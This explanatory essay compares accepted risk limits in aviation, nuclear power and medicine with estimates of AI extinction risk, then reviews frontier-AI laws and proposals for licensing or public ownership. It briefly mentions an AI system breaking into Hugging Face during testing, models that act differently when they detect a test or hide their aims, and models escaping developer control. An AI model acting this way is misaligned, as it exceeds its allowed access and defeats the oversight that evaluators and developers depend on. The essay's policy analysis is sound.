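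Even so, aviation's safety record is very good. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to regulate AI in the same way, counted only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people, but the airliner's design wasn't to blame.

### Medicines

America's drug laws grew out of disasters. *Certified Safe* recounts that in 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of a common drug for throat infections. The company had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. The liquid contained a chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died.

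In 1938 Congress made companies submit evidence of safety before they could sell a new drug. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) didn't object within 60 days, the company could start selling it. That rule nearly let thalidomide onto the market. Frances Kelsey, the FDA doctor who handled the application, kept asking for more data, and each request restarted the 60 days, until doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress gave the FDA 180 days, required proof that a drug is effective as well as safe, and barred companies from selling a new drug until the FDA approved it.

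Unlike the other two regulators, the FDA has no fixed limit on risk. It weighs the harm against the benefit, so it may approve a cancer drug that kills some patients but would refuse a headache pill that did the same. Nor do trials prove safety in a strict sense. If n patients take a drug and none of them dies from it, statisticians can be 95% confident only that the true death rate is below about

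3/n.

International guidelines suggest testing a medicine on about 1,500 people if it is meant for long-term use against a condition that isn't life-threatening. Even if none of them die from it, the drug's death rate could still be one in 600. The FDA accepts this risk because doctors report problems once a drug is on sale, and the agency can then order a warning or withdraw approval.

### Comparing these limits with 10%

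Evan Hubinger estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, or about 1% a year. The figures below are yearly risks of death for one person.

| Source of the risk | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Accidents at a nearby nuclear plant, American goal | 1 in 2 million |
| A nuclear plant, British "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in 1 million |
| A nuclear plant, British "unacceptable" level | 1 in 10,000 |
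| AI, if the chance of extinction is 10% in a decade | 1 in 95 |

On these figures, the risk from AI is about 100 times the level British regulators would refuse to accept from a nuclear plant, and about 20,000 times the American goal. Spread evenly over the hours of the year, it is more than 1,000 times the limit for a catastrophic failure in flight.

The comparison is imperfect, most obviously because one can check the other industries' figures against experience. The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have suffered serious core damage, one each at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, worse than the American target. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement with no such record to check it against, and it could easily be far too high. But even if it were 100 times too high, the yearly risk would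 still be at the British limit.

The 10% also covers a whole technology, while the limits apply to one plant or one kind of failure. Suppose all the companies together release 50 frontier models in a decade, and each model carries an equal, separate share of the risk. Each release then has about a 0.2% chance of killing everyone, which is still 20 times the risk of death that a British plant may impose on a neighbour in a year. Everybody is also exposed to every release, whereas a person lives near one or two nuclear plants at most.

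The comparison is also too favourable to AI because regulators are stricter about accidents that kill many people at once. In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed treating the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a site as intolerable if such an accident was expected more than once in 5,000 years. American AI laws also use 50 people to define a catastrophe, but they set no limit on how likely one may be.

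### What AI law requires at the end of 2026

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws aimed at frontier models. The last column compares the largest fine with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, which was equivalent to $68bn a year.

| Law | Duties before or at release | What counts as a catastrophe | Largest fine | Equivalent revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1bn of damage, in one incident | $1m per violation | 8 minutes |
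| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same, and register with the state | The same | $1m, then $3m for later violations | 8 minutes, then 23 |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | The same as New York, though the framework isn't due until 2028 | The same | The same as New York | 8 minutes, then 23 |
| EU AI Act | Test the model, then assess and reduce "systemic risks" | No number. It covers large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15m if that is more | 11 days |

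None of these laws makes release, or profit, depend on proof that a model is safe.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one that is "foreseeable and material" and in which the model contributes to the harm in one of three ways. The model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it might escape the control of its developer or user.

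A developer with revenue above $500m has to summarise its assessment of these risks on or before the day it releases a model. The law doesn't stop the release even if the summary reports a high risk. The company can be fined for lying about the danger or for breaking its framework, which it writes itself. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

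The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* looks more like licensing, because it bars a large developer from developing, releasing or running a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not the safety of its models.

Both states nearly adopted stronger rules. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have banned releases carrying an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the governor vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025, but the final version of the RAISE Act left it out. The amendments that removed it also cut the maximum fines from $10m and $30m to $1m and $3m, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

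Illinois goes furthest of the three. From 2028, large developers there must pay for a yearly independent audit. Latham & Watkins explain in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) that neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and that payment may not depend on the result. But the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act, so a company that followed its own procedures could pass even if its model were very dangerous.

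The European rules come closest to those for aircraft and drugs, because developers have to reduce the risks as well as describe them. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, though it doesn't have to approve the model first. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed a voluntary code under which they set a level of acceptable risk in advance and hold back any model that exceeds it. But each company chooses its own level, which aircraft makers such as Boeing are not allowed to do.

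A European fine could hurt a company, but the maximum depends on the previous year's revenue. Anthropic could have paid at most about $138m in 2026, 3% of its 2025 revenue. The Commission also relies on companies to report when something goes wrong. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and it is unclear exactly which incidents companies must report.

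The American federal government has only a voluntary scheme for reviewing new AI models. President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that gives officials 30 days to review a model. A draft had proposed 90 days, but the industry objected (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*). In August the White House decided not to publish the framework it would use for these reviews (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The public has little reason to trust the result of a secret review that companies can decline, and such a review can't substitute for the public's consent as a licence from a public authority might.

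### Proposals for approval before release

*Certified Safe* adapts the FAA's process to AI. A company planning a very large training run would first need permission, and would have to say what it expected the model to be able to do. During training, the regulator would list the conditions for release, and the company would plan an experiment to test each one. If the model passed, the regulator would specify how the company could use it and what it had to keep monitoring.

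Koessler and colleagues consider how a regulator might decide what to put on that list. They would start with a limit on risk, estimate which abilities would push a model over it, and require safeguards for any model with those abilities. Suppose the limit is a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance that a model helps someone carry out a biological attack. If 1,000 people a year would try, and the model gave each an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of success, the yearly risk would be about 10%. To meet the limit, the model would need safeguards that stopped all but one in 10,000 of those attempts. Koessler and colleagues don't think such estimates are reliable enough to decide a release alone, but they think a limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to talk itself into accepting more risk. They would like regulators to set the limit because they think regulators have the best right to do so.

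Others would rely less on a central regulator. A federal proposal described by DLA Piper (2026) would have the government license private organisations to audit developers. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would make certification by such bodies optional and reward certified companies with protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. He doubts that a government agency could adapt quickly enough. But a reckless company could choose not to be certified, and the protection would remove some of the pressure that liability puts on certified companies to be careful.

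Amodei has moved towards compulsory approval. In June 2026 he argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should treat frontier models like aircraft, and block or reverse a release if the model didn't meet high safety standards. Anthropic's accompanying proposal would cover models trained with a tenth of the computing power that brings a model under the state laws, and Anthropic's own *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for fines tied to worldwide revenue. His November essay set out five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*:

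1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers examine every frontier model, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with access much like an employee's.
4. A "speed limit" stops AI from improving itself without human involvement.
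5. The law moderates how fast AI advances across the whole industry.

The second principle goes well beyond any current American law. It also covers models that a company has not released, which a legislature would miss if it copied the rules for aircraft and drugs. Unlike a medicine in storage, an unreleased model can cause harm, as OpenAI's system did when it broke into Hugging Face during testing.

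It is less clear whether the company would have to prove that a model is safe or the government would have to prove that it is dangerous. Suppose testers find that a model behaves differently when it detects a test, and they can't tell whether that makes it dangerous. A drug company with evidence this inconclusive couldn't sell its drug. Under Amodei's November wording, the government might have to show that the risk was unacceptable before it could block the model, and this evidence wouldn't be enough. His June wording is closer to the rule for drugs. The November essay is only an outline, so he may not have meant to change anything. But evidence about frontier AI is so often inconclusive that the burden of proof could decide most cases.

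Deadlines raise the same problem. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) criticises a proposal for compulsory federal testing under which the testers couldn't block a release, and the company could go ahead if the testers missed their deadline. Congress adopted a similar rule for drugs in 1938 and abandoned it in 1962.

### If nobody can measure the risk

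The most serious objection to requiring proof of safety is that nobody can supply it. If no company can show that its model has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the rule bans harmless models along with dangerous ones.

A company can show fairly easily that a weaker model is safe, because the model can't do the dangerous thing however hard a tester pushes it. If a model could do it, safety is much harder to show, because the company has to show that its safeguards will hold and that the model isn't hiding its aims.

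Whether to delay such a model depends on the cost of each mistake. If a year's delay costs the world $5 trillion in lost benefits, and removing a 1% risk to everybody is worth $80 trillion, the delay is worthwhile if there is more than one chance in 16 that the model carries such a risk and that a year's work would remove it. A regulator can judge this without a precise estimate, but it needs some reason to think the year would help, because otherwise the delay could go on for ever.

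Regulators in other industries also began without good estimates of risk. America has required certificates for aircraft since the 1920s, decades before anyone set a one-in-a-billion target for catastrophic failures. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests a similar path for AI, starting with broad principles and close supervision and adding detailed rules as officials learn more. But aviation regulators learned much of what they know from crashes, and no one could learn from human extinction.

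### Incumbents and foreign rivals

Approval would also favour companies that are already large. If approval cost $100m per model, Anthropic would spend about 0.15% of a year's revenue on it, while a company with $500m in revenue would spend a fifth. With fewer competitors, the licensed companies could then make higher profits, which is the opposite of what people who object to those profits want. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of wanting regulation to gain this kind of advantage.

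A legislature can soften the effect by exempting small companies and charging the rest in proportion to their revenue. The exemptions need regular revision. Ball warns that a threshold based on today's best models will catch much smaller firms within a few years, and he would rather regulate the leading companies as a whole than individual models. But a small company with a very dangerous model should still need approval, because its revenue makes no difference to the people at risk.

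Companies might also move abroad to avoid a rule. If the rule applied to sales, a foreign AI company would still have to meet American standards to sell in America, just as Airbus needs American approval to sell aircraft there and foreign drug makers need the FDA's. But a model can endanger Americans without being on sale in America, so controlling sales isn't enough.

Stanton reports that Amodei's answer is to combine domestic rules with limits on China's access to AI technology. He would block exports of advanced chips and the equipment to make them, stop Chinese companies from renting computing power remotely, and protect American models from theft. If these limits kept China far enough behind, American companies could wait for approval without being overtaken. The limits would not make a Chinese model safe once China had built one, so the two governments would need an agreement for that.

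Congress may not pass even the domestic part. Democrats take control in January 2027 and have promised AI legislation, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses, so supporters would need many Republican votes.

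## Would public or non-profit development be more legitimate?

If private profit is what makes frontier AI objectionable, moving the work to a government or a non-profit should remove the objection. A government may have the authority to expose people to a danger when a company doesn't, and an organization without shareholders may be more careful. These reasons are independent, because an elected government could have the right to run an AI laboratory and still run it recklessly, while a careful company could keep everyone safe without having any right to decide how much danger they face.

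A charity may be careful, but the public doesn't elect its directors, so it has no special authority to endanger people. OpenAI, for example, had no more right to do so when it was a charity than it has now.

### Who elected them?

Amodei has said that people like him shouldn't be making the decisions about AI. When a television interviewer asked in November 2025 who had elected him and Sam Altman, he replied, "No one. Honestly, no one," and said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few people making such decisions (Fortune, 2025). In a September 2026 clip posted by Rupar (2026), he said it had always been "very strange that this technology is being built by a private company". He added that the government and the public need "a stake", by which he probably meant a say in the decisions rather than shares, since he gave this as the reason Anthropic had supported regulation. *Anthropic CEO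 Says He's 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he prefers joint governance to control by the government alone. Altman has gone further, saying it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

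Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he says, but still doesn't want him to set the pace. Karpf points out that bank supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires it, whereas Anthropic has chosen to let its evaluators in.

Political philosophers have developed this kind of objection in arguments about privatisation. Suppose a court sentences a thief to two years in prison, but a neighbour gets to him first and locks him in a cellar for exactly two years. The thief loses the same amount of freedom, but the neighbour has kidnapped him rather than punished him. In *The Case Against Privatization* (2013), the legal philosophers Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel argue that some acts, including punishment and war, have to be done by officials in the public's name. Officials must defer to the public's view of what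 should happen, and elected politicians can step in while the officials work. A contractor follows its contract and otherwise uses its own judgement, so Dorfman and Harel think its acts remain its own, not the public's.

Chiara Cordelli's argument in *The Privatized State* (2020) starts from Immanuel Kant's view that without a state, even well-meaning people would wrong one another, because each would impose his own view of everybody's rights on his equals. Cordelli thinks governments recreate this problem when they give private organisations wide discretion over other people's lives. Her objection applies to charities as well as companies, because a person who depends on a kind donor is still subject to someone else's private will.

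If going to war is a decision for the public, then surely so is deciding how much risk of extinction everyone must bear, even though companies developed frontier AI themselves and no government privatised it. A company might still do the work once a public body had made that decision. But AI developers make many choices during training that no regulator could specify in advance. If private power is illegitimate because it involves wide discretion, a licence would have to come with very close supervision.

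Critics doubt that it matters so much who employs the people doing the work. The law professor Alexander Volokh points out that a civil servant is also a private person whom the state pays to do a job. Prison guards can serve or ignore the public interest whether they work for the government or a contractor. The philosopher Richard Arneson goes further and treats political institutions as tools that are legitimate if they produce better results than the alternatives. On his view, if companies were reliably safer than governments, their lack of a public mandate would be no objection.

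Volokh's point is a good reason to look at how closely officials supervise the work rather than who pays the staff. Arneson's view is less helpful here, because people disagree about which results would be better. Two people can agree on all the facts, yet one would accept a 2% risk of extinction for a cure for cancer and the other would refuse it, so they need a fair way to settle the disagreement. A national government can offer one, though only to its own citizens.

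### The bomb and the atmosphere

The American government has run a project that some of its scientists feared might end life on Earth. In 1942, physicists preparing to build an atomic bomb asked whether its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, which might make the surrounding air fuse too and spread the reaction around the world.

The fire would spread only if the burning air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost energy as radiation. Hans Bethe soon calculated that it would not. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the full argument in an August 1946 report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. They defined a safety factor as the energy lost divided by the energy gained, so the fire would go out if the factor was above one. They found that losses always exceeded gains, even with pessimistic assumptions about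 nitrogen, although the safety factor fell to about 1.6 at temperatures that no bomb then planned could reach.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. But its last sentence, which Häggström quotes, warned that "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" made more work "highly desirable". The government tested the first bomb in July 1945, more than a year before the date on the report, so the people who approved the test can't have read that warning and relied on the earlier calculations instead.

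Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, was reported in 1959 as saying he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Bethe later disputed that anyone had calculated such a figure. If Compton did set that limit, it was more than 30,000 times stricter than accepting a 10% risk, but a few scientists would have secretly decided how much risk to impose on more than two billion people.

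No investor stood to make money from the Trinity test. DuPont, which built the reactors for the bomb's plutonium, took a fee of $1 on top of its costs. The scientists had feared that Germany would get the bomb first, but they carried on after Germany surrendered, two months before the test. A race and the momentum of a large project can drive people to take a potentially catastrophic risk even without a profit motive.

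The Manhattan Project's authority was also weaker than it looks. An elected president had approved it, but most members of Congress didn't know what they were funding, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. The public couldn't object because it didn't know about the danger. Wartime secrecy may have been justified, but it removed most of the advantage a public decision has over a private one.

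The case is some evidence that public developers are cautious, because the physicists checked and were right. But in 1954 scientists at a government laboratory underestimated the power of a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, because they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would add almost nothing. They expected it to release the energy of about six million tonnes of TNT. The explosion was two and a half times as large, and fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

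### Are public bodies more careful?

A government laboratory could wait without worrying about a share price, and it wouldn't need to release one model to pay for the next. But governments also want to win wars, impress voters and stay ahead of other countries, and officials who cause a disaster seldom lose their own money.

The limited evidence from other industries doesn't favour public owners. David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro (2016) compared public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities in America. The public ones broke environmental laws more often, and regulators were less likely to penalise them. Catherine Hausman (2014) studied American nuclear reactors that price-regulated utilities had sold to companies with a stronger financial interest in running them well. Safety didn't get worse after the sales, and by some measures it improved. A reactor earns nothing while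 it is shut down, so its owner has a financial reason to prevent faults. That incentive is much weaker for extinction, because no company would survive to bear the losses. These studies therefore don't show that private AI laboratories are safer, but they suggest that a public laboratory would need an outside regulator as much as a private one.

How careful a government would be also depends on who is in charge of it. In September 2026, President Trump rejected calls for more AI oversight despite the industry's warnings, according to PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026). If his administration had owned the laboratories then, the person with the final say would have been less worried about the danger than Amodei was.

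### What public development could mean

People have proposed several ways to make frontier AI more public. Everyone would bear the risk of extinction under all of them, so the table shows who would lose money if the work failed.

| Proposal | Who decides | Who loses money | Who gets the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalise the companies | The national government | Taxpayers, and the old owners if the government doesn't pay them | The national government |
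| An international laboratory | Member governments | Taxpayers in member countries | Member countries |
| A public competitor | A public agency, for its own models only | Taxpayers | Users of the public models, while companies keep their own profits |
| A public fund with half the shares | Company boards, with public commissioners voting half the shares | The fund and the other shareholders | American residents and the other shareholders |
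| A 5% government stake | Company boards | Mostly private shareholders | Mostly private shareholders |

### Seizing the companies

Nationalisation is the most drastic of these. The journalist Spencer Ackerman called for it in October 2026 in an essay for the news site Zeteo, arguing that "a weapon of mass destruction" can't be left with oligarchs (Ackerman, 2026, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*). Some readers thought he wanted to bail the companies out. When he reprinted the essay three days later, he replied that the owners should get nothing and that the issue was sovereignty, which "the people must win" (Ackerman, 2026, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*).

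He would use the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president have government orders filled first when national security requires it. He had explained the idea a year earlier in *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, published in Forever Wars. He expected the AI boom to collapse and the companies to ask for public money. The government could then make them sell their services for almost nothing, or put them into receivership, with the Pentagon in a leading role.

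Ackerman admitted that the Act may not allow outright nationalisation. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War, and the next year Congress let the Act's power to requisition property lapse. He hoped that Congress would restore that power, or that a different court would abandon the 1952 ruling. The Constitution is another obstacle, because it requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes. Anthropic and OpenAI were together worth about $2.85tn in November 2026, roughly 40% of what the federal government spends in a year. The collapse he was counting on hadn't happened, and within three weeks of his reprint Anthropic's shares were trading well above their offer price.

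Nationalisation would end private profit from the companies it covered. But it wouldn't by itself make their models safer, since the government would take over the same staff, computers and half-understood systems.

Public development would also put an extraordinary amount of power in the government's hands. Amodei warned in June that a fully automated army of drones could obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to refuse, and that AI could work out intimate details of every citizen's life from widely available information. He has an obvious interest in keeping his company, but Anthropic did refuse to let the military use its models for mass surveillance, and its managers could hardly have done so if the Pentagon had owned it. Secrecy would probably increase too, because governments classify weapons research, and outside evaluators would then find it harder to publish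 their findings.

Adam Thierer makes the economic case against public ownership in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He thinks companies discover what works by trying different ideas, and that officials would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches to support. He also objects to "soft" nationalisation, in which the government takes shares or a cut of the profits, and prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

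His argument is convincing for most uses of AI, where a company that makes a mistake loses customers and others learn from it, but much less so for a mistake that could kill everyone. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, takes more account of that difference. He was replying to the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett, who compared AI to nuclear technology and argued that the public deserves a share of what its research and data made possible. Khanna answers that inspectors can guard uranium, but code has already spread across borders and onto millions of laptops. He also thinks it would be senseless to nationalise thousands of small companies that build harmless tools. He accepts that the case for public ownership is strongest for frontier models, where he predicts it might make AI safer but would very likely also make it slower and less capable.

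Slower progress is part of the appeal of public development for people who think frontier AI is moving too fast. But a government trying to win a race might move quickly. The Manhattan Project went from an army office to a nuclear explosion in about three years.

### A laboratory shared between countries

An international laboratory would give more of the people at risk a say than nationalisation would, and fewer governments would be racing one another. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Member countries would ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits among themselves.

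Supporters of such plans often point to CERN, the European physics laboratory, where each member country has one vote on the governing council and richer members pay more. CERN shows that governments can run a large scientific project together for decades. But its members don't have to stop doing particle physics at home. Its yearly budget is also under $2bn, while Anthropic alone has committed about $800bn to computing power.

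A closer precedent is the plan America proposed to the United Nations in 1946. An international authority would have owned or managed every dangerous stage of atomic energy, and no country could have used its veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. America would have given up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted America to disarm first, and the plan failed. China and America would face the same question today about who stops first, and it would be harder to settle because a training run is easier to hide than a uranium plant.

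A joint laboratory would be easier to set up without a ban on development elsewhere, but it would then be one more competitor. With a ban, it would have the best claim to authority of all these proposals, but it would also have a monopoly on what might be the most powerful technology ever made. Countries outside it would share the danger without having a vote.

### A public competitor

Governments could leave the companies alone and build their own models alongside them. In 2023 the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued that AI "should also be developed by the public", in an article summarised by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. They admitted that the American government doesn't perfectly protect people's data or interests, but thought it too risky to leave the technology entirely to untrustworthy companies.

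Switzerland has tried public development on a small scale. In September 2025, two of its public universities and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model whose training data and methods anyone can inspect. Such a model gives schools and hospitals an alternative to commercial models and lets researchers study how it works. Apertus was far weaker than the leading models of the time, so it added little danger, but it gave the public no control over the laboratories building those models.

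A government that spent enough to catch up would risk speeding up the race, as the careful companies did before it. A public laboratory could avoid that by spending its money on testing other developers' models and publishing safety methods, instead of trying to build the strongest model itself.

### Shares for everyone

The most detailed bill in Congress would leave AI companies in business but take half their shares. Senator Bernie Sanders published the bill, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time tax, payable in shares, on companies with more than $200m a year in AI sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). A company like Google would have to separate its AI business from the rest so that the tax applied only to AI. The fund could never sell its shares or use its money to bail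 the companies out.

Seven commissioners would vote the shares held by the AI sovereign wealth fund that Bernie Sanders has proposed. The president would nominate them from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. They could use their votes to block decisions that hurt the public, according to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The office expects the fund to be worth $7tn and to pay out 5% a year, or about $1,000 for everyone in America.

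It isn't clear where the $1,000 would come from. Sanders told reporters that it would come from dividends, but Anthropic plans to pay none. A 5% annual dividend on half of a company worth $1.6tn would be $40bn. If Anthropic paid its other shareholders the same amount, the total would be $80bn a year, more than its annualised revenue in late 2026. The bill might therefore slow AI development by reducing the money available for it, though safety research would lose funding too.

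Even if the money arrived, it wouldn't make anyone safer, and people outside America would get none of it. At the American value of $10 million per life, $1,000 a year compensates a person for a 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death. If the chance of extinction is 10% over a decade, the right payment is roughly a hundred times larger.

The votes matter more than the money, because commissioners who thought a model was too dangerous could oppose its release. But half the shares might not give them control. At Anthropic, the founders could still outvote them on most matters unless the law overrode the company's charter. The commissioners would also depend on politicians for their jobs. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* warns of their "sweeping influence" well beyond AI.

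David Sacks rejected the bill's 50% stake but admitted that it appealed even to conservatives, and blamed AI executives for talking up the risks without explaining the benefits (Fortune, 2026). Trump has talked about making the public "essentially" a partner in the companies. OpenAI has offered the government a 5% stake, and Sebastian Mallaby suggested in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* that the company might be trying to make friends in Washington. At OpenAI's November valuation, 5% is worth about $62bn, or a little over $180 for each American, but it would give the government almost no power to stop a release.

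A shareholding may also make the government less willing to use the power it already has. In 1998 the largest American cigarette companies settled states' lawsuits over the harm done by smoking, promising 46 states more than $200bn over 25 years. Five years later, an Illinois judge ordered one of the companies, Philip Morris, to pay $10.1bn for misleading smokers about light cigarettes, and to put up a $12bn bond before it could appeal. The company warned that it might miss its next payment to the states. Dozens of states then asked the court to lower the bond because they depended on the settlement money.

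A government with shares in AI companies would face the same temptation whenever its regulators found a reason to stop a release. If a long pause halved the companies' share prices, Sanders's fund would lose $3.5tn, and every American's yearly payment would fall by about $500.
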